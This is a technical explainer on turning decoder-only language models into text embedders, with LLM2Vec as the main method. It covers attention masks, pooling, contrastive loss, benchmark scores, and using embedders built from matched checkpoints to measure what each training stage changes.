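# Text embeddings from decoder-only language models as a tool for diagnosing the effects of training

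## Text embeddings, language model training and the idea of the diagnostic

A text embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a whole text. All the vectors have the same length, and texts with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. Search engines, recommendation systems and programs that group documents by topic use embeddings because comparing two vectors takes far less computation than comparing two documents. For some years, most embedders came from encoder models such as BERT, which represent text but do not write it. *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later shift towards decoder-only language models, the kind behind chatbots, which predict the next piece of text from the pieces before it.

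A decoder-only language model goes through several stages of training, and any of them may change how it represents text. One way to measure the change is to make one embedder from the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) before a stage and another from the checkpoint after it, then compare their vectors for the same texts. This method measures changes in the model's internal representations, which can change without its answers changing, and vice versa.

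### Hidden states and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer.

Information moves between tokens through attention. From the incoming hidden states, a layer computes a query vector $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ for each token $i$, using matrices that training has set. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of value vectors:

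$$\mathbf{o}_i=\sum_{j\in A(i)} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l\in A(i)}\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_l/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $A(i)$ is the set of tokens that token $i$ can attend to, which the attention mask determines. With causal attention, $A(i)$ contains token $i$ and the tokens before it, while with bidirectional attention it contains every token in the text.

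Decoder-only models use the causal mask because they have to predict text that does not exist yet. The mask is a handicap for embeddings because it prevents a word's hidden state from reflecting the words that follow. For example, "bank" has the same hidden state in "the bank of the river" and "the bank of England", since the words that settle its meaning come later. In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was partly why researchers had been slow to build embedders from decoder-only models. Their conversion recipe, also called LLM2Vec, begins by removing the mask.

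### Pooling and cosine similarity

A text of $n$ tokens has $n$ hidden states at each layer, so the amount of output grows with the text. In Mistral-7B, one of the models that BehnamGhader and colleagues converted, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 40,960 numbers at the last layer, and a thousand-token article about four million. An embedder has to reduce both to a single vector of 4,096. The rule that does this is called pooling, and three versions are common. With $\mathbf{h}_i$ for the hidden state of token $i$ and $\mathbf{e}$ for the embedding, they are:

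$$\text{last token:}\quad \mathbf{e}=\mathbf{h}_n$$

$$\text{mean:}\quad \mathbf{e}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i$$

$$\text{position-weighted mean:}\quad \mathbf{e}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\mathbf{h}_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{i}{1+2+\dots+n}$$

Last-token pooling uses the final token because it is the only one that can draw on the whole text under a causal mask, but this makes the embedding depend on a single position. *SGPT* (2022) proposed the position-weighted mean, a compromise that includes every token but gives later ones more weight. It beat both last-token pooling and the plain mean in that paper's tests. BehnamGhader and colleagues also found it the best choice for models with causal attention. After they converted the models to bidirectional attention, the plain mean did better, as one would expect when early tokens can also draw on the whole text.

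The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, whatever their lengths. Suppose a model's hidden states have only two numbers each, and a three-token text gives $\mathbf{h}_1=(6,0)$, $\mathbf{h}_2=(0,3)$ and $\mathbf{h}_3=(0,6)$. The position weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. A second text has a single token with hidden state $(3,4)$, so its embedding is $(3,4)$ under any of the pooling rules.

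| Pooling rule | Embedding of the three-token text | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2, 3) | 18 / (√13 × 5) ≈ 0.998 |
| Position-weighted mean | (1, 4) | 19 / (√17 × 5) ≈ 0.922 |
| Last token | (0, 6) | 24 / (6 × 5) = 0.800 |

Every row uses the same model and the same texts. A change of pooling rule can therefore look like a change in the model, so anyone comparing two models has to use the same rule for both.

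### Contrastive training

Pooling alone rarely gives good embeddings, because next-token prediction puts no pressure on a model to make the average of its hidden states a useful summary. Most embedders therefore go through contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. The standard loss is InfoNCE. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, write it as:

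$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,p)/\tau)}{\sum_{d\in B\cup\mathcal{N}}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,d)/\tau)}$$

The query $q$ is a text such as a question, and the positive $p$ is a passage that matches it. $B$ is the set of passages in the current training batch. It contains $p$ and the passages that belong to other queries, which serve as wrong answers without extra encoding. $\mathcal{N}$ holds hard negatives, which are wrong passages that are close to the query; Chan and colleagues used three per query. $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The fraction is the correct passage's share of the total score, so the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one.

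The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close negatives from distant ones. For example, with a positive at similarity 0.8 and two negatives at 0.7 and 0.5, the temperature of 0.02 that Chan and colleagues chose gives the positive 99.3% of the score and a loss of about 0.007, which leaves little to correct. At 0.05, the positive gets 88% and the loss is about 0.13, so training continues to separate it from the negatives. *SGPT* uses a temperature of 20, but it multiplies by the temperature where Chan and colleagues divide, so its value is equivalent to 0.05 here.

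### Linear probes and benchmarks

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression fitted to vectors while the model that produced them stays frozen. BehnamGhader and colleagues, for instance, fitted one to hidden states to predict each word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information in an easily readable form, but this does not show that the model uses that information when it writes.

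Researchers most often evaluate embedders on MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022), which contains 58 datasets and covers 112 languages. Its eight kinds of task include retrieval, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. Most of them compare embeddings directly, usually by cosine similarity. The classification tasks fit a logistic regression to the embeddings, so they are linear probes. No embedder in the original tests led on every kind of task, so an average score can hide losses on some kinds behind gains on others. *MMTEB* (2025) expanded the collection to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and selected 131 of them for MTEB(Multilingual), which Chan and colleagues use.

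*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) tests retrieval where shared words and topics are not enough to identify relevant documents. It contains 1,384 real queries in 12 datasets. Seven datasets come from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where a web page counts as relevant only if a well-rated answer cites it and every annotator agrees that it helps. The other five cover coding and mathematics, where a relevant document might be a differently worded problem that can be solved with the same theorem. The embedder that led the MTEB leaderboard in May 2024 scored 59.0 on MTEB's retrieval tasks and 18.3 on BRIGHT. Both scores are nDCG@10, a measure out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents are placed nearer the top of the first ten results.

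BRIGHT is useful for studying training because it overlaps with the mathematics and code on which developers train reasoning models. This overlap is also a reason to interpret gains on BRIGHT carefully. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) introduces a successor, BRIGHT-PRO, that builds only on the StackExchange part, on the grounds that the coding and theorem parts depend heavily on specialised syntax and formal logic.

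### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually follows. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with further questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

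Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example responses from people or other models. When the examples pair instructions with answers, it is usually called instruction tuning. After this stage, the model in Lambert's example replies that the capital is Paris.

Preference training replaces the single correct continuation with a judgement between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which response people would prefer. The language model then writes responses of its own, and training makes those with high predicted reward more likely. In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

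$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a reward model. It works directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, raising the probability of the first relative to the second.

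Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its signal from a program that checks the response. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. In the simplest case, $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 otherwise. The method also suits code that must pass tests and instructions with a checkable format. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained with RLVR because every prompt in its data allowed an unambiguous check, which avoided the need for a reward model whose errors might swamp the signal.

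RLHF and RLVR can share an objective and an optimiser, but they reward different things. A verifier gives a correct proof the same score whether its tone is rude or courteous, and it does not score tact, caution or justified refusals at all. Preference training exists to shape those qualities, and Lambert describes it as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. A finding that RLVR barely changes the embeddings would therefore leave open how training on human preferences affects them.

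Finished models are usually trained on several kinds of signal. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million instruction examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek-R1, which made RLVR widely known, had a final training stage that combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. Comparing a base model with its finished version therefore measures the combined effect of all the training in between.

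Open model families with intermediate checkpoints allow finer comparisons. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents one such family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how its 7-billion-parameter versions were trained. The base model was trained on about six trillion tokens in the main part of pre-training. The "Think" line was then trained with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, DPO on about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning, with a checkpoint after each stage. A separate "RL-Zero" line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

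### The matched comparison

The diagnostic holds everything constant except the checkpoint. Let $M_0$ be the model before a stage of training and $M_1$ the model after it. $C$ is the conversion into an embedder, including the mask, the pooling rule and any contrastive training. $T$ is a set of texts, and $m$ is a measure such as a benchmark score. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = m\big(C(M_1),T\big)-m\big(C(M_0),T\big)$$

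and the claim is that $\Delta$ reflects the training between $M_0$ and $M_1$. Some measures take both sets of vectors at once and return a similarity, but the logic is the same.

The claim holds only for a matched pair, in which $M_1$ was trained directly from $M_0$. Chan and colleagues require this in their study and give both embedders of a pair the same architecture and training recipe. A checkpoint's origin needs checking because names can be misleading. The SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3's "Instruct" line starts from the "Think" line's SFT checkpoint, so comparing it with the base model would measure the effect of two rounds of fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues call the starting point of each pair its "base", but in one of their RLVR pairs that starting point had already been through SFT on reasoning traces. Contrastive training also gives slightly different results from run to run. Their benchmark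 figures are means over three random seeds, and a gap no larger than the spread between seeds is not evidence of an effect.

Conversion may erase a real difference between even a well-matched pair of models, because contrastive training changes the weights of both using the same data and objective. Chan and colleagues followed one pair through 782 steps of this training and found that the two models became markedly more alike within the first 200. If the models' embeddings then score the same, the earlier training stage may have changed little, or the conversion may have overwritten its changes. Also measuring the hidden states before conversion helps to distinguish between these explanations.

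The conversion can also introduce differences between models. BehnamGhader and colleagues passed the same Wikipedia paragraph through several models with and without the causal mask, before any further training. Removing the mask drastically changed the hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B at almost every layer, while those of Mistral-7B stayed nearly the same. A comparison of the two models without the mask would therefore reflect both what each represents and how much removing the mask disrupts it. Models in a matched pair share their pre-training, which lowers this risk, but later training could still change how much the removal disrupts a model, and the result would look like a change in how the model represents meaning.

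Studies that use the diagnostic measure both how good the vectors are and how they are arranged, and one can change without the other. Rotating every vector in the worked example by ninety degrees turns $(2,3)$ into $(-3,2)$ and $(3,4)$ into $(-4,3)$. Their cosine similarity is still 0.998, so retrieval scores based on cosine similarity don't change, but a linear probe fitted before the rotation would fail because it relies on the old directions. Measures of arrangement are designed to detect some changes and ignore others. Linear CKA compares the overall layout of two sets of vectors regardless of rotation, and effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set really uses.

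## How LLM2Vec turns a generative model into a text embedder

BehnamGhader and colleagues designed LLM2Vec to turn any decoder-only language model into an embedder without labelled data. The method removes the causal mask, trains the model to use the tokens that the mask had hidden, and then trains the model so that the average of its hidden states serves as an embedding. They tested it on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and scored the models at successive steps, so their results show what each step contributes.

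### Removing the causal mask

An attention mask is a table with a row and a column for each token, where a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ allows token $i$ to attend to token $j$. The causal mask has ones on the diagonal and to its left, and zeros elsewhere. For a six-token sentence, it allows 21 of the 36 possible pairs. LLM2Vec fills the whole table with ones and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

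The other 15 pairs never occurred in pre-training, so the model was never trained to weight later tokens, and any error in one layer's output feeds into the next. BehnamGhader and colleagues therefore thought this step alone might make the embeddings worse, and for three of their four models it did.

### Masked next token prediction

The second step is masked next token prediction (MNTP), which trains the model to use context from both sides. It hides some of the tokens, and the model has to recover them. Take the sentence "The bank of the river flooded", count each word as one token and hide "river":

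| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | The | bank | of | the | river | flooded |
| Model's input | The | bank | of | the | _ | flooded |

The gap is necessary because attention is now bidirectional. Without it, the model could copy the answer from position 5 and would learn nothing about context.

If "river" is masked at position 5, masked next token prediction (MNTP) predicts it from the hidden state at position 4, whereas BERT would use the one at position 5. MNTP uses position 4 because decoder-only models are pre-trained to predict the next token at each position, so the hidden state there already predicts token 5. MNTP keeps that task but lets the model also use the tokens after the gap. Predicting "river" from position 5 would be a new task for the same weights, because the hidden state there was trained to predict token 6.

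Under the causal mask, the hidden state at position 4 reflects only "The bank of the", which might continue with "river" or "year". With bidirectional attention it can also reflect "flooded". Suppose this raises the probability of "river" from 0.2 to 0.8. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, then falls from 1.61 to 0.22. Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026), in *BidirLM*, give the general form, which in slightly different notation is:

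$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MNTP}}=-\sum_{i\in H}\log p_{i-1}(x_i\mid\tilde{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here $H$ is the set of hidden positions, $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is the text with those tokens hidden, and $p_{i-1}$ is the prediction from position $i-1$. To test whether the shift by one position matters, they also adapted two small models, Gemma3-270M and Qwen3-0.6B, with both MNTP and BERT's version, hiding between 10% and 40% of the tokens. MNTP had the higher average at every masking rate in both models.

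Because of this shift, the best place to find information about a word after MNTP is one position earlier, so BehnamGhader and colleagues took each word's vector from there. In the example, the vector for "river" would come from the hidden state at the second "the". Averages over a whole text don't need this correction.

The models had no mask token, so BehnamGhader and colleagues used an underscore. They picked the share of tokens to mask separately for each model, by trying rates from 20% to 90% and comparing scores on a sentence-similarity dataset. They chose 20% for three of the models and 80% for Mistral-7B. Tuning the rate for each model makes sense when the goal is to get the best embedder from each, but a matched comparison should use one rate for both checkpoints.

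### Contrastive learning with SimCSE

MNTP improves the hidden states of individual tokens, but it does not train their average to summarise a text. The third step does this with SimCSE, a contrastive method that Gao, Yao and Chen published in 2021. SimCSE creates matching pairs without labels by encoding every sentence twice with dropout, which sets a random selection of the model's internal values to zero. The selection differs between passes, so each sentence gets two slightly different embeddings. These are the matching pair in the InfoNCE loss, and the other sentences in the batch are the wrong answers. Encoder models usually use a dropout rate of 0.1 with SimCSE, but BehnamGhader and colleagues found this too low for larger decoder-only models and used 0.3.

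Much of the effect can come from pushing unrelated sentences apart. Suppose a batch has 128 sentences, the temperature is 0.05, and a sentence's two embeddings have a similarity of 0.95. If its similarity to each of the 127 other sentences is 0.85, the matching embedding accounts for 5.5% of the total score and the loss is 2.9. If those other similarities fall to 0.45, the share rises to 99.4% and the loss is almost zero, although the matching pair's similarity is still 0.95.

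*LLM2Vec-Gen* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026), a later paper about a different embedder, argues that SimCSE largely preserves how a model arranges similar texts. Training on labelled pairs instead rearranges texts according to which passages count as relevant to which queries. If this is right, SimCSE is the better choice for a diagnostic, because more of the original arrangement would survive the conversion.

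### Training data, adapters and cost

Both training steps use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the corrected matrix is

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, then $B$ is 4,096 by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by 4,096. BehnamGhader and colleagues set $r$ to 16 and $\alpha$ to 32, which gives the correction 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. After MNTP, they merged the correction into the weights so the model kept what it had learned, then started a new correction for SimCSE.

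Both steps used text from English Wikipedia, which BehnamGhader and colleagues chose because all four models had presumably been pre-trained on it. If so, the conversion adds little knowledge and mainly teaches the model to attend to later tokens and to represent whole sequences. They could not confirm the assumption because the models' full pre-training data is not public.

Each step lasts only 1,000 updates, or 32,000 passages for MNTP and 128,000 sentences for SimCSE at the batch sizes used for the larger models. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, MNTP took about 100 minutes and SimCSE about three hours on a single 80 GB A100 GPU. At that rate, a researcher could convert both checkpoints of a matched pair, with three random seeds each, in about 28 hours. Evaluating Mistral-7B on all of MTEB took longer, about 44 hours on eight such GPUs, so BehnamGhader and colleagues did their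 detailed comparisons on a subset of 15 tasks.

A short conversion is also less likely to overwrite what the diagnostic is meant to measure. Boizard and colleagues saw such losses when they extended MNTP on English text from 10 billion to 30 billion tokens. Gemma3-270M lost 7 points on Arabic retrieval, while Qwen3-0.6B lost 1.5 points on judging steps in mathematical solutions and 2 points on code retrieval.

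The opposite risk is stopping the conversion too early. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, removed the causal mask from a decoder-only model with a billion parameters and went straight to contrastive training on sentence pairs. The correlation between the model's similarity scores and human judgements rose from 0.39 to 0.84 within 100 updates. The share of attention going to later tokens took much longer to settle. It was 0.39 after 100 updates and reached 0.62 only after 3,000.

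Okada and colleagues used batches of 4,096 pairs, so those first 100 updates covered more text than LLM2Vec's whole SimCSE step. LLM2Vec may therefore finish while a model's attention is still changing, although its MNTP step, which they left out, could speed up the adjustment. If one checkpoint adapts faster than the other, $\Delta$ will partly reflect that difference in speed. Comparing the two embedders at several points during conversion would help detect this effect.

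### Scores after each step

BehnamGhader and colleagues evaluated the models on the 56 English datasets that then made up MTEB. The table gives the average scores achieved without labelled training data.

| Model | Causal attention | Mask removed, no training | After MNTP | After MNTP and SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 35.05 | – | 41.43 | 49.42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 44.54 | – | 45.70 | 55.36 |
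| Mistral-7B | 42.46 | 46.86 | 49.43 | 56.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.98 | 30.56 | 48.84 | 56.23 |

Mistral-7B's score of 56.80 was the best of any unsupervised embedder at the time. BERT scored 38.33 without further training and 45.45 after SimCSE.

Removing the mask had opposite effects on the two models scored at that stage. Llama-3-8B lost more than 13 points, and its retrieval score fell from 15.17 to 3.90. Mistral-7B gained more than 4 points, which led BehnamGhader and colleagues to suspect that its pre-training had included some bidirectional attention. The first column uses the position-weighted mean and the others use the plain mean, so the change of pooling accounts for part of these differences. On the 15-task subset, which has plain-mean scores both with and without the mask, removing the mask raised Mistral-7B's score from 43.00 to 50.07 and lowered LLaMA-2-7B's from 45.83 to 38.22.

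MNTP more than repaired the damage to Llama-3-8B, adding 18 points. On the subset, LLaMA-2-7B scored 53.55 when SimCSE was applied with causal attention intact, 44.13 when it directly followed mask removal, and 58.97 when MNTP came between the two. A thousand SimCSE updates were evidently too few for this model to recover from mask removal. MNTP made little difference to Mistral-7B, which scored 60.29 without it and 60.50 with it. A diagnostic that skipped MNTP could therefore measure how much mask removal hurts each checkpoint.

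The gains also differ greatly between kinds of task. Mistral-7B's retrieval score rose from 10.43 with causal attention to 38.05 with the full recipe, while its classification score rose only from 71.14 to 74.07. The classification score comes from a linear probe, so the original model's hidden states evidently already contained much of the information, but in a form that cosine similarity could not detect. A researcher who wants to know what a training stage added to a model can therefore learn a good deal from probes on the unconverted hidden states. Scores that depend on cosine similarity are not very informative until the conversion has made the vectors comparable.

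The choice of pooling method still matters after the full conversion. Mistral-7B then scored 53.67 on the subset with last-token pooling, almost 7 points lower than with mean pooling.

### Tests on words and shared prefixes

SimCSE improves embeddings of whole texts at some cost to the representation of single words. BehnamGhader and colleagues measured this with linear probes on three tasks: chunking, which groups words into phrases; named-entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations; and part-of-speech tagging. They fitted each probe to the hidden states of the last layer. The results for LLaMA-2-7B were:

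| Stage | Chunking | Named entities | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attention | 88.23 | 96.59 | 91.53 |
| Mask removed, no training | 78.24 | 92.31 | 90.62 |
| After MNTP | 91.61 | 97.16 | 92.61 |
| After MNTP and SimCSE | 89.66 | 96.05 | 90.53 |

BehnamGhader and colleagues ran the same tests on Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B and Mistral-7B. In all three models and on all three tasks, scores were lower after SimCSE than after MNTP alone. For both LLaMA models, the full recipe scored slightly below the original causal model on named entities and parts of speech. The researchers had expected a decline, since SimCSE trains the average over a sentence and does not reward keeping its words distinct.

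The masking rate also affected word and sentence representations differently. Hiding 80% of the tokens gave Mistral-7B its best sentence embeddings but prevented it from learning good representations of words, so the word-level tests used a version trained at 20%. A study of how post-training changes a model's handling of grammar or names should therefore probe the model before SimCSE training, and possibly with a different MNTP setting from the one that gives the best MTEB score. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) uses the public LLM2Vec models to compare how the training steps affect the representation of word meaning.

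Another test checks whether the hidden states of early words contain information from later ones. It uses 35 artificial sentence triples from the work on Echo embeddings, a method that feeds each text to the model twice. All three sentences in a triple begin with the same words. In one triple, the shared opening is that a woman loves to travel in summer. In the first sentence she prefers cold places, the second paraphrases this, and in the third she prefers hot, busy resorts. BehnamGhader and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the shared opening only, then compared the first sentence's average with those of the other two.

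With causal attention, the opening has the same hidden states in all three sentences, so both comparisons would give a similarity of 1. If the model uses later words, the opening's hidden states should be more similar between the two sentences with the same meaning. For Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, removing the mask and training with MNTP was enough to separate the two cases clearly. Mistral-7B gave the higher similarity to the sentence with the same meaning even before MNTP.

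Thirty-five invented triples are too few to measure how well a model uses later context, but they can show whether it uses that context at all. The test is small enough to run on both embedders of a matched pair. If only one passed, a difference in their benchmark scores would more likely come from a failed conversion than from the training stage under study.

### The supervised variant

LLM2Vec can also prepare a model for training on labelled pairs. BehnamGhader and colleagues used a public collection of about 1.5 million examples, including questions with matching passages and pairs of duplicate questions. They trained for another 1,000 updates in batches of 512, using both hard negatives and the other passages in the batch as negatives. For comparison, they trained the original models with causal attention in the same way.

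| Model | Causal attention | After MNTP | After MNTP and SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 60.44 | 61.85 | 61.96 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 62.96 | 64.14 | 64.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.20 | 64.80 | 64.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.87 | 65.01 | 64.90 |

Supervised training on labelled data raised every score and removed most of the differences between methods and between models. The full recipe's lead over causal attention fell from between 11 and 14 points to between 1.0 and 1.6, and SimCSE made almost no difference to the final result. Mistral-7B's lead over Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, which has less than a fifth as many parameters, fell from 7.4 points after the unsupervised recipe to 2.8 after supervised training.

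If supervised training can hide most of the gap between a 7-billion-parameter model and a much smaller one, it could easily hide the effect of a modest stage of post-training, which the diagnostic is meant to detect. Some of the difference does remain visible early in supervised training. BehnamGhader and colleagues saved the supervised models every 25 updates and found that those converted with LLM2Vec reached good scores sooner. A comparison of two checkpoints that uses labelled data should therefore report the whole training curve, since the checkpoints may reach similar final scores at different speeds.

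### The models behind the scores

Three of the four models that BehnamGhader and colleagues converted had already been through post-training. These were the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B and the instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The fourth, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, was a base model that its developers had made by pruning LLaMA-2-7B (removing parts of the network to make it smaller).

The experiments therefore include no two models that differ only in chat or instruction tuning. The closest pair is Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which scored 49.42 and 55.36 after the full recipe. These models differ in size and pruning as well as chat training, and BehnamGhader and colleagues used a smaller SimCSE batch for the smaller model, so the effect of chat training can't be isolated from the scores. Comparing Mistral-7B with Llama-3-8B is no better, because they come from different developers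 and both had instruction tuning.

In their evaluation, BehnamGhader and colleagues put a short instruction before each query, such as a request to retrieve passages that answer the question. They left the instruction's tokens out of the average, but with bidirectional attention the instruction still influences the query's hidden states. This complicates using the evaluation to compare a base model with its post-trained version, because an instruction-tuned model might make better use of the instruction. Running the evaluation with and without instructions would show how much of the difference between the two checkpoints depends on them.

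BehnamGhader and colleagues later extended their public code to Gemma, Qwen-2 and newer Llama models, so the same conversion is available for more matched pairs than they tested. Their 2026 work, *LLM2Vec-Gen*, still did not include a matched pair, because all 11 Qwen and Llama models they converted were post-trained versions.

### LLM2Vec among embedding methods in 2026

LLM2Vec embedders are no longer competitive. In March 2024, the supervised Mistral-7B version ranked sixth on the MTEB leaderboard and first among models trained only on public data. MTEB now has a newer English version with 41 tasks, whose scores are not comparable with those above. On this version, the 2026 paper by BehnamGhader and colleagues reports an average of 56.8 for Qwen3-8B with the unsupervised recipe and 65.7 for the best supervised LLM2Vec model. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) scores 71.7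 with only 677 million parameters. The main evaluation in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) includes several embedders built from decoder-only models, such as NV-Embed-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but not LLM2Vec.

However, high scores are of limited use to a diagnostic, and some of the methods used to achieve them would be harmful. Jina AI trained its model partly by distillation, in which the model learns to reproduce the embeddings of a larger embedder, in this case Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Converting two checkpoints this way would move both towards the same outside model, so their vectors would contain less information about their own training. LLM2Vec's unsupervised steps use no other embedder and no labels.

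Most developers have kept contrastive learning and dropped MNTP. Boizard and colleagues describe contrastive training alone as the dominant approach, and Okada and colleagues cite common practice as one reason for leaving MNTP out. Dropping MNTP is probably safe when there are millions of labelled pairs, because contrastive training on that many pairs can itself teach a model to use later tokens. But MNTP can still help. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, contrastive training alone gave good general embeddings but worse results when they later fine-tuned the whole model for a specific task. Models that went through MNTP first matched or beat the alternatives on every task.

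Developers also disagree about the causal mask. Google's EmbeddingGemma uses bidirectional attention, while Qwen3 Embedding keeps causal attention. *Causal2Vec* (2025) argues that removing the mask creates a mismatch with pre-training and may make it harder for a model to use what it has learned. It keeps the mask and adds a token that a small bidirectional encoder computes from the whole text. *Learn Before Represent* (2026) reports on a model that gave better embeddings with causal attention than with bidirectional attention. That model had first learned to compress text into a few tokens under the causal mask. Removing the mask may have disrupted that skill, so the result may not apply to other models.

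For a diagnostic, keeping the causal mask is useful because it leaves the model closer to the state in which its developers trained it. In the 2024 experiments, SimCSE with causal attention scored a moderate 5 to 7 points below the full recipe on the 15-task subset. Lower scores are acceptable in a matched comparison as long as both checkpoints go through the same conversion. Repeating the comparison with and without the mask would show whether a difference between the checkpoints depends on the mask.

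## What the conversion itself changes in the vectors

An embedding from a converted model depends on both the backbone (the underlying language model) and the conversion. To separate their effects, researchers compare the same backbone's vectors before and after conversion. They can also use pooling and prompts to extract embeddings without changing the weights, which shows how much was available without further training.

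### The words that embeddings point to

A language model's last layer, the output layer, scores every token in its vocabulary. It stores one vector per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state. Embedders discard this layer. In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) passed finished text embeddings through the backbone's output layer to see which tokens scored highest, a technique called the logit lens.

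The study covered eight embedders built on GPT-Neo, OPT, LLaMA and Mistral. They included two SGPT models, the supervised version of LLM2Vec, and GritLM, which was trained to generate text as well as embed it. The other four used prompts, and two of those also had contrastive training. Nie and colleagues embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with each model, then pooled the hidden states of its unconverted backbone in the same way for comparison.

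One example is a sentence about a composer whom the game company Ubisoft chose because it wanted music with Persian elements. The highest-scoring tokens for unconverted GPT-Neo include "in", "the", "to" and "and". For an SGPT model with the same backbone, they include "Persian", "music", "musical" and "Iranian", although "Iranian" does not appear in the sentence.

Three measures summarise the overlap between a text and its highest-scoring tokens. Let $T_i$ be the set of distinct tokens in text $i$, $K_i$ the size of that set, and $\hat{T}_i^{K}$ the $K$ highest-scoring tokens for its embedding. Over $N$ texts:

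$$\text{Hit@}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{T}_i^{K}\cap T_i\neq\varnothing\big]$$

$$\text{local alignment}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{|\hat{T}_i^{K_i}\cap T_i|}{K_i},\qquad \text{global alignment}=\frac{\big|\bigcup_i(\hat{T}_i^{K_i}\cap T_i)\big|}{\big|\bigcup_i T_i\big|}$$

Hit@K is the share of texts with at least one match. Local alignment is the average share of a text's tokens that match, and global alignment is the share of the collection's vocabulary that matches somewhere. For example, the sentences "the cat and the dog slept", "the bank and the river flooded" and "the king and the queen married" each have five distinct words, and together they have eleven.

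| Invented embedder | Matching words | Hit@5 | Local alignment | Global alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconverted | "the" and "and" in all three | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 |
| Converted | "cat", "flooded", "queen" | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 |

In the real results, Hit@10 was high with and without conversion for every backbone except LLaMA, so it is of little use for measuring what conversion does. Global alignment was higher after conversion for all eight embedders. Adding contrastive training to the prompted OPT and LLaMA models lowered local alignment and raised global alignment, as in the invented example. Conversion made the words more specific to each text, and some were related words that the text did not contain.

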